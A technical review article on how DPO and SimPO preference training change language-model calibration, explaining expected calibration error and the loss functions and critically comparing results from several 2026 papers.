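# Calibration collapse under DPO and SimPO preference training: confident errors and accuracy loss

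## Calibration, and how DPO and SimPO train a model

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities can be used to calculate the model's confidence in an answer. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A well calibrated model may still make many mistakes, but it makes most of them with low confidence, so a user or software can filter them out.

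Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and simple preference optimisation (SimPO) are usually applied after a model has been pre-trained on a huge body of text and given supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example responses. Both methods train on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that a person or another model preferred. The label may not reflect whether either response is true. In some runs, the model becomes more confident and less accurate. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a calibration error of 0.36 before preference training, 0.38 after DPO and 0.39 after SimPO. In other runs, calibration hardly changes or improves. Interpreting these results requires knowing which measure of confidence the researchers used and what the two methods reward.

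### Where a confidence comes from

A model's confidence is easiest to measure on multiple-choice questions, where the researcher can read off the probability of the option letter that the model picked. The model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) used this method on questions from the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

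Free-text answers have no option letter. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, but that number shrinks with each extra token, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead:

$$\bar p = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token, $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it, and $T$ is the answer's length. Huang and colleagues used this measure on 22,267 factual questions and counted a wrong answer as a confident error when $\bar p$ was at least 0.95.

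The geometric mean still depends partly on length. If a surname splits into four tokens, and the first has probability 0.6 and the other three are nearly certain once the first is given, the geometric mean is 0.88. If the name split into two tokens, the mean would be 0.77, even though the uncertainty about the person's identity would be the same. Such a four-token name passes the 0.95 threshold once the probability of its first token reaches about 0.81.

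Full sentences instead lower the average, because words like "The" and "official" have many natural alternatives. An SFT version of the open model Mistral-7B, which answered in roughly 10 to 12 tokens, made only 13 confident errors at the 0.95 threshold, against 186 for the base model. At a threshold of 0.80, the SFT version made more, 1,473 against 1,341. Huang and colleagues rely on both effects in ways that are hard to reconcile. In one proof they treat the later tokens of a name as near certain, yet they also cite extra spread in late tokens to help explain why confident errors made up 13.2% of a 2,000-question pilot and only 7.25% of the full set, where the answers were longer. To get around length, they also report how spread out the probabilities are at the first token. This helps when the answer is a bare name, but when a reply opens with "The", certainty about the first token is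 little evidence of certainty about the fact.

A third way to get a model's confidence is to ask in the prompt how sure it is, and have it answer in words or as a percentage. This is called verbalised confidence. The answer is itself generated text, and *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns from its training text how people express confidence, not how often they are right when they do. That is a position paper promoting a different kind of model. But *ConfTuner* (2025), which tries to repair verbalised confidence rather than replace it, starts from much the same premise that ordinary training does not explicitly teach a model to put its confidence into words.

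These readings can differ for good reasons. The probability of an answer's tokens applies only to one wording, and a model that is sure of a city may still divide its probability between "New York" and "New York City". Using option letters avoids that problem, but only because the candidate answers have already been written out. A stated percentage can follow human habits of speech and not match the token probabilities. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) therefore doesn't treat the signals as interchangeable, since a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated statements of confidence, or the reverse.

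*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared stated confidence with token probability on the same questions. Average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above average token probability and 60 to 78 points above accuracy. It is unsettled which signal deserves more trust. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier comparisons that disagree, and shows that the signal that appears better can change with how the comparison is set up, even when the answers are identical. A claim that preference training harmed calibration is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which kind of confidence was measured.

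### Expected calibration error

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as the condition that, among predictions with confidence $p$, the share of correct ones is exactly $p$, for every $p$ from 0 to 1. No finite test set can check that at each possible value. The usual remedy is to sort the answers into $M$ bins by confidence, often ten, and compare averages within each bin. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the result:

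$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in that bin, $n$ is the total number of answers, acc is the share of answers in the bin that are correct, and conf is the average confidence of all answers in the bin.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with 0.9 confidence and gets 42 of them right, which is 70%. It gives the other 40 with 0.5 confidence and gets 20 right. The first bin has a gap of 0.2 and holds 60% of the answers, so it contributes 0.12 to ECE. The second bin has no gap, so ECE is 0.12. Now suppose that after further training the model gives the same 62 right answers and 38 wrong ones, all with 0.95 confidence. All the answers fall in one bin with a gap of 0.95 − 0.62, so ECE rises to 0.33 while accuracy stays at 62%.

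Two other scores often accompany ECE. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

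| 100 answers, 62 right | Mean confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 at 0.9 (42 right), 40 at 0.5 (20 right) | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| All at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence doesn't help identify errors. If it gave all 100 answers a confidence of 0.62 and 62 were correct, ECE would be zero but AUROC would still be 0.5. ECE also tends to come out too high on small test sets, which matters when the runs being compared differ by a few hundredths.

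One piece of algebra makes ECE much easier to interpret. If the model is overconfident in every bin, then conf exceeds acc everywhere and the absolute-value signs can go:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\text{conf}(B_m) - \sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\text{acc}(B_m) = \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}$$

The weighted averages over the bins equal the averages over all the answers, so if two checkpoints are both overconfident in every bin, the rise in ECE from one to the other is the confidence the model gained plus the accuracy it lost. In the example, the whole 0.21 rise in ECE came from added confidence. If the retrained model had got only 55 answers right, ECE would have been 0.40, and the rise of 0.28 would have been 0.21 of added confidence and 0.07 of lost accuracy. Correcting the model's confidence afterwards can undo the added confidence, but it cannot restore the lost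 accuracy.

ECE is at least as large as the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, and equals it only when all the bins err in the same direction. For example, if a model gives 50 answers at 0.9 confidence and 50 at 0.5, with 35 right in each group, mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so their difference is zero. ECE is 0.20, because it counts both the overconfidence in the first group and the underconfidence in the second as error.

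The identity also helps check published figures. For Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* reports an accuracy of 0.157, an ECE of 0.497 from token probabilities and an ECE of 0.783 from stated confidence. If the model was overconfident throughout, the identity gives a mean token confidence of about 0.65 and a mean stated confidence of about 0.94.

A model's confidence can still be informative when its ECE is high. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found ECEs of 0.16 to 0.27 for the raw stated confidence of four models. It then fitted an isotonic regression, a non-decreasing step function that maps each stated confidence level to the accuracy observed at that level, and the ECE dropped to between 0.005 and 0.032. Most of the error was therefore in the scale of the stated confidence, not in how it ranked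 the answers.

### What earlier work found before and after post-training

Neural networks were overconfident before they were used in modern chatbots. In 2017, Guo and colleagues showed that a 110-layer image classifier's average confidence was well above its accuracy, while a small network with a 1990s design had an average confidence close to its accuracy. They argued that this happens because a large network that already classifies almost all its training examples correctly can still lower its loss by becoming more confident about them.

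Pre-trained language models appeared better calibrated. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, tested two early pre-trained models, BERT and RoBERTa, on inference, paraphrase and commonsense tasks, and found them calibrated on data like their training data. In March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report showed that the pre-trained model's confidence on multiple-choice exam questions closely tracked its accuracy, and that post-training had weakened the match. That post-training used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which DPO was introduced to simplify two months later, so the finding is a precedent for the DPO results rather than an example of them.

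*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three models of one lineage: the base model Mistral-7B, a version with SFT, and a version with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The paper attributes the difference to whether the training loss is proper, meaning that a model minimises it, on average, by reporting the true probabilities. The cross-entropy loss used in pre-training and SFT is proper, but the DPO loss is not proper with respect to answers. This is a reason to expect poor calibration after DPO, though a comparison of one lineage with a single checkpoint per stage cannot separate the effect of the loss from the effects of the preference data and training settings.

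### The DPO loss, term by term

Reinforcement learning from human feedback has two steps. The first fits a reward model, which scores each response, to the preference labels. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that response $y_w$ to prompt $x$ beats response $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The second step trains the language model to maximize reward minus a penalty for drifting from a frozen copy of the starting model. The penalty is beta ($\beta$) times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

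Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that the second step has a known solution. Write $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the frozen copy, the reference model. The best model for a given reward multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales them to sum to one. Solving this for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

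where $Z(x)$, the rescaling factor, would be hopelessly expensive to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another. What remains goes into the Bradley–Terry model, and the reward model drops out. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training, and $\Delta(y)$ for the change in a response's log-probability since the start:

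$$\Delta(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The fraction compares the model's present probability for the response with the reference model's. With $y_w$ as the chosen response and $y_l$ as the rejected one, the loss for a single pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(y_w) - \beta\,\Delta(y_l)\big)$$

and training minimises its average over all the pairs. Beta times $\Delta(y)$ is the response's implicit reward, and the expression inside $\sigma$ is the preference margin. The loss falls as the margin grows.

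At the start of training, the model and the reference model are the same, so $\Delta$ is zero for both responses and the margin is zero. The gradient, the direction in which training moves the model's parameters, raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$. The $\sigma$ factor is 0.5 at the start and falls to 0.12 at a margin of 2, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model still ranks wrongly or barely ranks right. When Rafailov and colleagues raised the one log-probability and lowered the other without this weight, the model's summaries broke down into a single repeated word.

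The DPO loss has no term for whether the chosen response is true or for its absolute probability. It depends only on how much the log-probability of the chosen response has changed from the reference model, minus the same change for the rejected response, so both responses can become less likely while the loss improves. A large DPO margin is also a poor guide to confidence in the sense used earlier. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, found that in almost half of the training pairs where the DPO reward ranked the chosen response higher, the model still gave the rejected response the higher average log-probability per token.

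### The SimPO loss, and what gamma adds

That mismatch was part of the case for SimPO. Generation involves no reference model, the argument goes, so training should score responses with the quantity that guides generation, which is roughly the average log-probability per token. The SimPO loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\Big)$$

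where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. The reference model is gone, and with it the explicit anchor to the starting point. Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate and varied data to keep the model close to where it began. They saw no collapse with proper tuning, but grant that in principle a SimPO model could reach a low loss and still degenerate.

Dividing by length keeps long responses from dominating. In their tests, the correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability was 0.34 with the division, 0.82 without it, and 0.59 for DPO. Without the division, the model also produced long, repetitive text.

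With a target margin of gamma ($\gamma$), the expression inside $\sigma$ equals $-\gamma$ when the two responses have equal average log-probabilities. It reaches zero only when the chosen response's average is higher by $\gamma/\beta$. Past that point, the gradient keeps weakening as the lead grows, but it does not vanish.

SimPO's reward is $\beta$ times the average log-probability per token, which is the logarithm of $\bar p$, the geometric-mean confidence defined earlier. SimPO therefore directly trains a number that researchers use as confidence. With $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$, the chosen response needs a lead of 0.5 in average log-probability, so its $\bar p$ must be 1.65 times the rejected one's. If the rejected response's $\bar p$ is 0.5, the chosen one's must reach 0.82. If the rejected response's $\bar p$ is above 0.61, it must fall, because the chosen one's cannot exceed 1. In the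 four main set-ups of Meng and colleagues, $\gamma$ ranged from 0.3 to 1.6 and the required factor from about 1.1 to 2.2. They found that a larger $\gamma$ lowered the log-probability of the chosen responses and, past some point, the quality of the text. They suspected a trade-off between fitting the preferences and keeping the likelihoods well calibrated.

### Why the two betas are on different scales

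Rafailov and colleagues used a DPO beta of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. Meng and colleagues searched values from 0.01 to 0.1 for DPO and used 2.0 to 2.5 for SimPO. SimPO's beta can be twenty times larger without making the training twenty times stronger, because DPO's beta multiplies a sum over all the tokens of a response, while SimPO's multiplies an average.

For example, a chosen and a rejected response might each have 200 tokens and start with equal log-probabilities. If training raises the chosen response's total log-probability by 10 and lowers the rejected one's by 10, the DPO margin with a beta of 0.1 goes from 0 to 0.1 × 20 = 2. For SimPO, the average log-probabilities per token differ by only 20/200 = 0.1, so with a beta of 2 the score difference goes from 0 to 0.2, and with a gamma of 1 the expression inside $\sigma$ is still −0.8. The same change in the model therefore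 reduces the $\sigma$ factor in DPO's gradient from 0.5 to 0.12, but reduces SimPO's only from 0.73 to 0.69.

SimPO's per-token scale is $\beta/|y|$, which is 0.01 for these responses, a tenth of DPO's 0.1. The two scales are equal at 20 tokens, and for a five-token answer SimPO's is four times DPO's. The ratio depends on the length of the responses in the training data, so no single factor converts one scale to the other.

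Beta also has a different role in each method. In DPO, it comes from the penalty for leaving the reference model, and a higher value keeps the ideal solution closer to that model. SimPO's loss has no such penalty, and beta only sets how quickly the loss levels off as the difference in average log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses grows. So a finding that a higher beta helps or hurts calibration under one method does not carry over to the other.

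### "Calibrated" rewards are something else

The preference-training literature also uses the word "calibrated" for a property that has nothing to do with being right. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, call an implicit reward calibrated when it has the same scale as the true reward, which for every prompt and response in the data means

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}$$

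Ordinary preference data contain no true rewards, so Cal-DPO assigns a reward of +1/2 to each chosen response and −1/2 to each rejected one. It then adds a squared penalty that pulls their log-ratios towards $1/(2\beta)$ and $-1/(2\beta)$, which are +5 and −5 when $\beta = 0.1$. The penalty is meant to stop the chosen response from losing probability during training, which the plain DPO loss permits. Xiao and colleagues distinguish this kind of calibration from the calibration of confidence.

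"Calibration" has another meaning in SLiC-HF, a method from about the same time as DPO. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes its "rank calibration loss", which penalises the model until the chosen response's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by a fixed amount. This loss concerns how the model ranks the two responses, again not whether they are true.

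A method with "calibrated" in its name doesn't necessarily lower ECE. The only way to find out is to compare the model's confidence with how often its answers are correct. Suppose annotators preferred a fluent false answer. With a beta of 0.1, a model that exactly satisfies Cal-DPO's definition of calibration is about 150 times as likely to give that answer as the reference model was.

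## How much calibration error changes after DPO and SimPO

Four papers from 2026 compare confidence with accuracy before and after DPO, and two of them include SimPO. ECE rises by 0.02 or 0.03 in one paper, stays level or rises depending on the test data in another, and falls in the other two. The papers also differ in what the preference pairs rewarded, how confidence was measured, and which model served as the baseline, so their figures can't be compared directly without accounting for these differences.

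### One epoch from a common starting model

Huang and colleagues trained two copies of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter chat model that Mistral had already post-trained. One copy got DPO with a beta of 0.1 and the other got SimPO with a gamma of 1.0. Each made one pass through 3,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses rated by an AI judge. The original model and both trained copies then answered the same 22,267 factual questions, 12,509 from PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects, and 9,758 from the quiz collection TriviaQA. The researchers measured each model's confidence from its own token probabilities.

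| Model | ECE | Accuracy | Implied mean confidence | Confident errors (0.95 or above) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.357 | 47.8% | 0.835 | 1,615 |
| After DPO | 0.378 | 47.1% | 0.849 | 1,641 |
| After SimPO | 0.390 | 45.4% | 0.844 | 1,687 |

The paper does not report mean confidences, so the values here are ECE plus accuracy. That sum equals mean confidence only if the models were overconfident in every bin, which seems a fair assumption for models this overconfident.

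If it holds, SimPO's ECE rose by 3.3 points, of which 2.4 are lost accuracy and 0.9 are added confidence. DPO's rose by 2.1 points, of which 0.7 are lost accuracy and 1.4 are added confidence. So SimPO ended with the worse ECE even though it added less confidence than DPO. Huang and colleagues write that SimPO suffers the most severe overconfidence. It does have the largest gap between confidence and accuracy, but the gap widened mostly because the model got about 530 more questions wrong. Consistent with this, the entropy at the first token, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, fell from 0.91 to 0.80 under DPO and rose to 0.99 under SimPO. Rescaling the confidences afterwards could therefore remove about two thirds of the ECE increase under DPO, but less than a third under SimPO.

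These changes are small. DPO added 26 confident errors to the original 1,615, and SimPO added 72. SimPO's loss of accuracy is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of test questions, because the standard error of an accuracy on 22,267 questions is about 0.3 points. The paper gives one figure per method with no spread over seeds, so it doesn't show directly how much a second training run would differ. A comparison of beta values gives a hint, because it lists the same DPO setting again with 1,630 confident errors and an accuracy of 47.2%. The two listings differ by 11 confident errors, while the whole effect of DPO is at most 26.

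The ranking of the two methods is also uncertain. With a beta of 0.05, DPO reached an ECE of 0.389, nearly the same as SimPO, and made 1,701 confident errors, more than SimPO. Huang and colleagues attribute SimPO's result to its lack of a reference model. But they tested SimPO at only one setting and report its gamma without its beta, so their comparison can't separate the effect of removing the reference model from the effect of how strongly each method changed the model.

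Another DPO run used 3,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of dialogues with human preference labels. ECE ended at 0.362, only half a percentage point above the start, but confident errors rose to 1,718, more than after any one-epoch run on UltraFeedback. ECE averages over all answers, while the count of confident errors covers only those with confidence of 0.95 or above, so a model can get worse on its most confident answers with little change in ECE.

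### How much of the problem was already there

Mistral-7B-Instruct was already severely miscalibrated before this training, with an ECE of 0.357, and the training added another two or three points. Huang and colleagues' main claim, that post-training multiplies confident errors by 10 to 35, is about that earlier miscalibration. They base it on five pairs of models, each a base model and the chat version its maker released. The base models had ECEs between 0.017 and 0.097, and the chat versions between 0.262 and 0.400.

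That is by far the sharpest rise in any of the four papers, and the strongest candidate for the name "calibration collapse". But it reflects everything the developers did after pre-training, so nobody can attribute it to DPO or to preference training in general. Part of it also comes from the prompt. Mistral-7B-Instruct made 1,630 confident errors with its chat format and 864 with a bare question, against 63 for the base model. Huang and colleagues call the bare prompt identical to the base model's, but their appendix shows that the base model's prompt included an instruction and two worked examples that the bare prompt lacks.

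To separate the stages, they used two model families whose developers published each intermediate version. Tülu 3 starts from Llama-3.1-8B and goes through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether each answer is right. Zephyr starts from Mistral-7B and goes through SFT and DPO.

| Stage | Answer length in tokens (right / wrong) | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
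|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3: base | 2.5 / 2.6 | 63 | 4% |
| Tülu 3: SFT | 3.1 / 3.3 | 258 | 8% |
| Tülu 3: DPO | 3.2 / 3.5 | 621 | 12% |
| Tülu 3: reinforcement learning | 3.0 / 3.2 | 852 | 13% |
| Zephyr: base | 3.0 / 3.2 | 186 | 6% |
| Zephyr: SFT | 9.6 / 12.5 | 13 | 14% |
| Zephyr: DPO | 29.3 / 40.9 | 655 | 17% |

In Tülu 3, SFT multiplied the number of confident errors by four before preference training began. DPO then multiplied it by 2.4, and reinforcement learning by a further 1.4. DPO added the most errors in absolute terms, 363 compared with 195 for SFT.

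The last column, calculated from the paper's percentages, puts the increase in proportion. A calibrated model is wrong at most 5% of the time when its confidence is 0.95 or higher. The Llama base model met that standard, but the SFT version did not. After DPO, 12% of the confident answers were wrong, which is bad but much less so than "ten times as many confident errors" suggests. This is because the model became confident more often in general. Confident answers rose from 14% of all questions after SFT to 24% after DPO, and most of the newly confident answers were right. We don't know whether Tülu's overall calibration got worse at the DPO stage, because Huang and colleagues report neither ECE nor accuracy for the stages.

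Tülu's answers were about equally long from SFT onwards, so answer length can't explain much of its rise. Zephyr's odd figure of 13, by contrast, arises because its SFT version answered in full sentences. The DPO version answered in 30 or 40 tokens, and at that length the measure no longer reflects the model's confidence in the fact at issue. Suppose the first token of a name in a 30-token reply has a probability of 0.3, and the other 29 tokens have a probability of 0.99 each. The geometric mean is 0.951, so if the name is wrong, the reply counts as a confident error, even though the model gave that name a probability of only 30%.

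Huang and colleagues checked whether cutting off long replies distorted the count. Raising the limit from 32 to 64 tokens reduced the share of Zephyr replies that reached it from 49% to 35%, while the rate of confident errors only moved from 2.99% to 3.10%. This rules out truncation as the cause but doesn't address the dilution, so the jump from 13 to 655, which the paper presents as a nearly 50-fold increase, should carry little weight.

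### Figures that do not agree with each other

The paper also contradicts itself in several places, and some of the contradictions affect how to read the results above.

The most basic discrepancy is in accuracy. In the main table, every base model is more accurate than its chat version. Mistral-7B, for example, drops from 52.3% to 41.6%. In the breakdown by benchmark, every chat version is more accurate than its base model on both PopQA and TriviaQA, and Mistral's combined accuracy rises from about 35.8% to 47.6%. ECE rises steeply in both tables, so calibration worsens either way, but the explanation differs. If the main table is correct, post-training made the models less accurate, which accounts for part of the rise in ECE. If the breakdown is correct, the models became more accurate, so added confidence must account for the entire rise and also offset the gain in accuracy.

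The other contradiction is in the DPO results. The paper reports an ECE of 0.378 after one epoch in the comparison with SimPO, but 0.282 in the table that tracks training over ten epochs, even though the starting model and data are the same. This difference of 0.096 is several times larger than any effect of one-epoch training that the paper reports.

It looks as if one model's results ended up under another model's label. The row for one epoch of DPO in the ten-epoch table shows an accuracy of 47.6%, 1,630 confident errors and an ECE of 0.282. Combining the untrained chat model's results on the two benchmarks in the breakdown, weighted by the number of questions, gives the same three figures. The top token's average lead over the runner-up in the DPO row, 3.61, also equals the untrained model's figure in the SimPO comparison, where DPO raised it to 3.92. But the comparison of beta values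 also shows 1,630 confident errors for one-epoch DPO, so any mix-up is hard to correct from the published tables alone.

There are also smaller discrepancies. The Llama-3.1-8B base model makes 38 confident errors in the main table, 23 in the breakdown and 63 in the stage-by-stage count, so "13.7 times the base model" could be much too high or too low. It is safest to compare only figures from the same table. The DPO and SimPO figures do come from the same table, and the paper's other one-epoch tables, on beta and on HH-RLHF, also give DPO values near 0.377 at the default setting.

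### When the chosen response is the correct one

In UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, a preferred response can be false. Two groups working with Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, instead built pairs in which the chosen response was correct and the rejected one was incorrect. Both found that average ECE stayed level or fell on the tasks the model had trained for.

Parikh, Panchal and colleagues (2026), in *CATTO*, trained the model with SFT and then DPO as a baseline for their calibration-aware method. They sampled about ten answers to each training question from the larger model DeepSeek-R1, and used those that matched the known solution as chosen answers and the rest as rejected ones. At test time, the model wrote its reasoning and then a label, such as "B" or "entailment". They measured its confidence as the probability of the label's first token and averaged the results over five seeds.

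When Parikh and colleagues trained and tested on the same dataset, average ECE was 0.251 after SFT and 0.250 after DPO. They write that DPO raised ECE on most benchmarks. It did so on four of the five, but three of those increases were 0.004 or less. The largest increase, from 0.252 to 0.267, was on SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. On Reward Bench 2, where the model picks the best of four responses, ECE fell from 0.217 to 0.194. Accuracy improved on all five datasets.

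The split into confidence and accuracy does not hold for the DPO model on SNLI. The model was right 75.4% of the time, so its ECE could not have exceeded 0.246 if it had been overconfident in every bin. The reported ECE is 0.267, so the model must have been underconfident in some bins.

The results were worse when the model was trained on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and tested on the other datasets. ECE rose on four of the five. The largest increase was on ANLI, a harder dataset similar to SNLI, from 0.174 to 0.233, followed by CommonsenseQA, from 0.199 to 0.231. Accuracy also rose by about 3 to 6 points on each dataset, so DPO made the model more accurate even where it worsened calibration. If the ANLI models were overconfident throughout, their mean confidence rose from 0.48 to 0.60, about twice the increase in accuracy, which went from 31% to 37%.

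The models trained on MMLU did worse than chance on two tests, which means they failed at those tasks in some systematic way. Their ECE there is weak evidence about what DPO does to a working model. On Reward Bench 2, they scored 11% after SFT and 16% after DPO, when guessing among four options would give 25%. On a choice between two summaries, they scored 25% after SFT and 28% after DPO, when guessing would give 50%.

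The test sets were also small, with 500 questions each, except for Reward Bench 2, which had 187. The paper reports the spread across seeds but calls it a variance in one place and a standard deviation in another. If the numbers are variances, the increase on ANLI is 2.7 times its standard error, and no other change, on familiar or unfamiliar data, is as much as twice its standard error. If they are standard deviations, no change is large relative to its standard error.

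On the familiar datasets, Parikh and colleagues chose whichever of two learning rates gave the lower ECE on validation data, which also favours DPO. For the MMLU models, they fixed the rate in advance. The difference probably matters little, since their selection produced the same rate in 20 of the 25 DPO runs.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained separate copies of the same model with DPO and SFT, rather than applying DPO after SFT. They started from the released chat version of Qwen3-4B, whose post-training had ended with reinforcement learning, and trained each copy for 1,600 steps on the same material from seven tasks. DPO used a beta of 0.05 and a learning rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. For tasks with fixed labels, the chosen response was the right label and the rejected response was a random wrong label. For grade-school maths and trivia, the chosen response was a correct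 answer the model itself had produced, and the rejected response was an empty string.

For tasks with fixed labels, the researchers measured confidence as the probability of the model's label divided by the total probability of all permitted labels. For free-text answers, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and divided the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The training data included questions of this kind with right and wrong verdicts, so DPO acted directly on the probabilities that the researchers later used to measure confidence.

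Average ECE was 0.163 at the start, 0.117 after DPO and 0.034 after SFT. DPO therefore improved calibration, but much less than SFT did on the same data. The data were not matched exactly, because in 1,600 steps the SFT copy was trained on 51,200 examples and the DPO copy on 25,600 pairs.

Xie and colleagues attribute the fall in ECE to better accuracy, which rose from 78.2% to 81.3% under DPO. That explanation fits the four tasks with fixed labels, because ECE fell by slightly less than accuracy rose. It doesn't fit trivia without supporting documents, where accuracy slipped from 54.2% to 53.3% and ECE still fell from 0.255 to 0.172. The paper's bin-by-bin figures for this task give a mean confidence of 0.72 before DPO and 0.53 after, which is almost exactly the accuracy. ECE was still 0.172 because most confidences had moved close to zero or one. The 40% of answers with the lowest confidence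 were at practically zero, although 14% to 27% of them were right, depending on the bin, and the top half were at practically one, although only 62% to 90% were right.

They also conclude that DPO weakened the link between confidence and correctness, since average AUROC fell from 0.806 to 0.785. Almost all of that drop comes from one task, the maths problems, where AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629, and one task is not enough to support a general claim about DPO. Over the other six tasks the average hardly changed, because gains on some offset a loss on yes-or-no reading questions.

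### Confidence from an outside judge

The remaining measurement is the most favourable to both methods. *TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026) compared preference methods on open models with seven to eight billion parameters and found an ECE of 0.112 after SFT, 0.101 after DPO and 0.106 after SimPO. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 52.3% to 58.7% with DPO and to 60.1% with SimPO.

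However, Abas and colleagues broke each answer into separate claims, had a verifier estimate how likely each claim was to be correct, and used those estimates together with a judge model's confidence, rather than the model's own token probabilities. The resulting ECE measures how well these outside assessments match whether the answers are correct. The assessments could improve because the answers became clearer or easier to check, even if the model's token probabilities had become far too sharp, so the result doesn't contradict a rise in ECE measured from those probabilities. The differences are also small. Adding harmless distractions to the prompts raised the DPO model's ECE by 0.02, about twice the gap between SFT and DPO.

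### Where the rise is sharp and where it is mild

| Source and comparison | Confidence | Training runs | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues: Mistral-7B-Instruct, then DPO on UltraFeedback | Average over answer tokens | Single figure | 0.357 → 0.378 | 47.8% → 47.1% |
| Same model, then SimPO on UltraFeedback | Average over answer tokens | Single figure | 0.357 → 0.390 | 47.8% → 45.4% |
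| Same model, then DPO on HH-RLHF | Average over answer tokens | Single figure | 0.357 → 0.362 | 47.8% → 47.5% |
| Parikh and colleagues: Qwen3-4B, SFT then DPO, familiar datasets | Label token | Mean of 5 seeds | 0.251 → 0.250 | 68.2% → 70.0% |
| Same method, trained on MMLU, unfamiliar datasets | Label token | Mean of 5 seeds | 0.258 → 0.279 | 28.0% → 32.1% |
| Xie and colleagues: Qwen3-4B chat version, then DPO | Label, or "Yes" to a self-check | Single figure | 0.163 → 0.117 | 78.2% → 81.3% |
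| Same model, then SFT instead | Label, or "Yes" to a self-check | Single figure | 0.163 → 0.034 | 78.2% → 82.0% |
| Abas and colleagues: 7–8B models, SFT then DPO | Outside verifier and judge | Single figure | 0.112 → 0.101 | 52.3% → 58.7% |
| Same models, SFT then SimPO | Outside verifier and judge | Single figure | 0.112 → 0.106 | 52.3% → 60.1% |

None of the rows shows a collapse. The largest average increase is 0.033, for SimPO, and most of it probably comes from lost accuracy. The steep rises in these papers occur between base models and finished chat models, where preference training is only one of several possible causes, and in a run that Huang and colleagues continued for ten epochs, which ended with an ECE of 0.410.

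The comparisons that best isolate the preference stage start from one fixed model, change only the preference training, and read confidence from the model itself. The one-epoch runs of Huang and colleagues and the SFT and DPO rows of Parikh and colleagues do this. So does the Tülu 3 step from SFT to DPO, although it has counts of confident errors instead of ECE. Xie and colleagues instead test whether DPO or SFT makes better use of the same labelled data, and SFT gives much better calibration.

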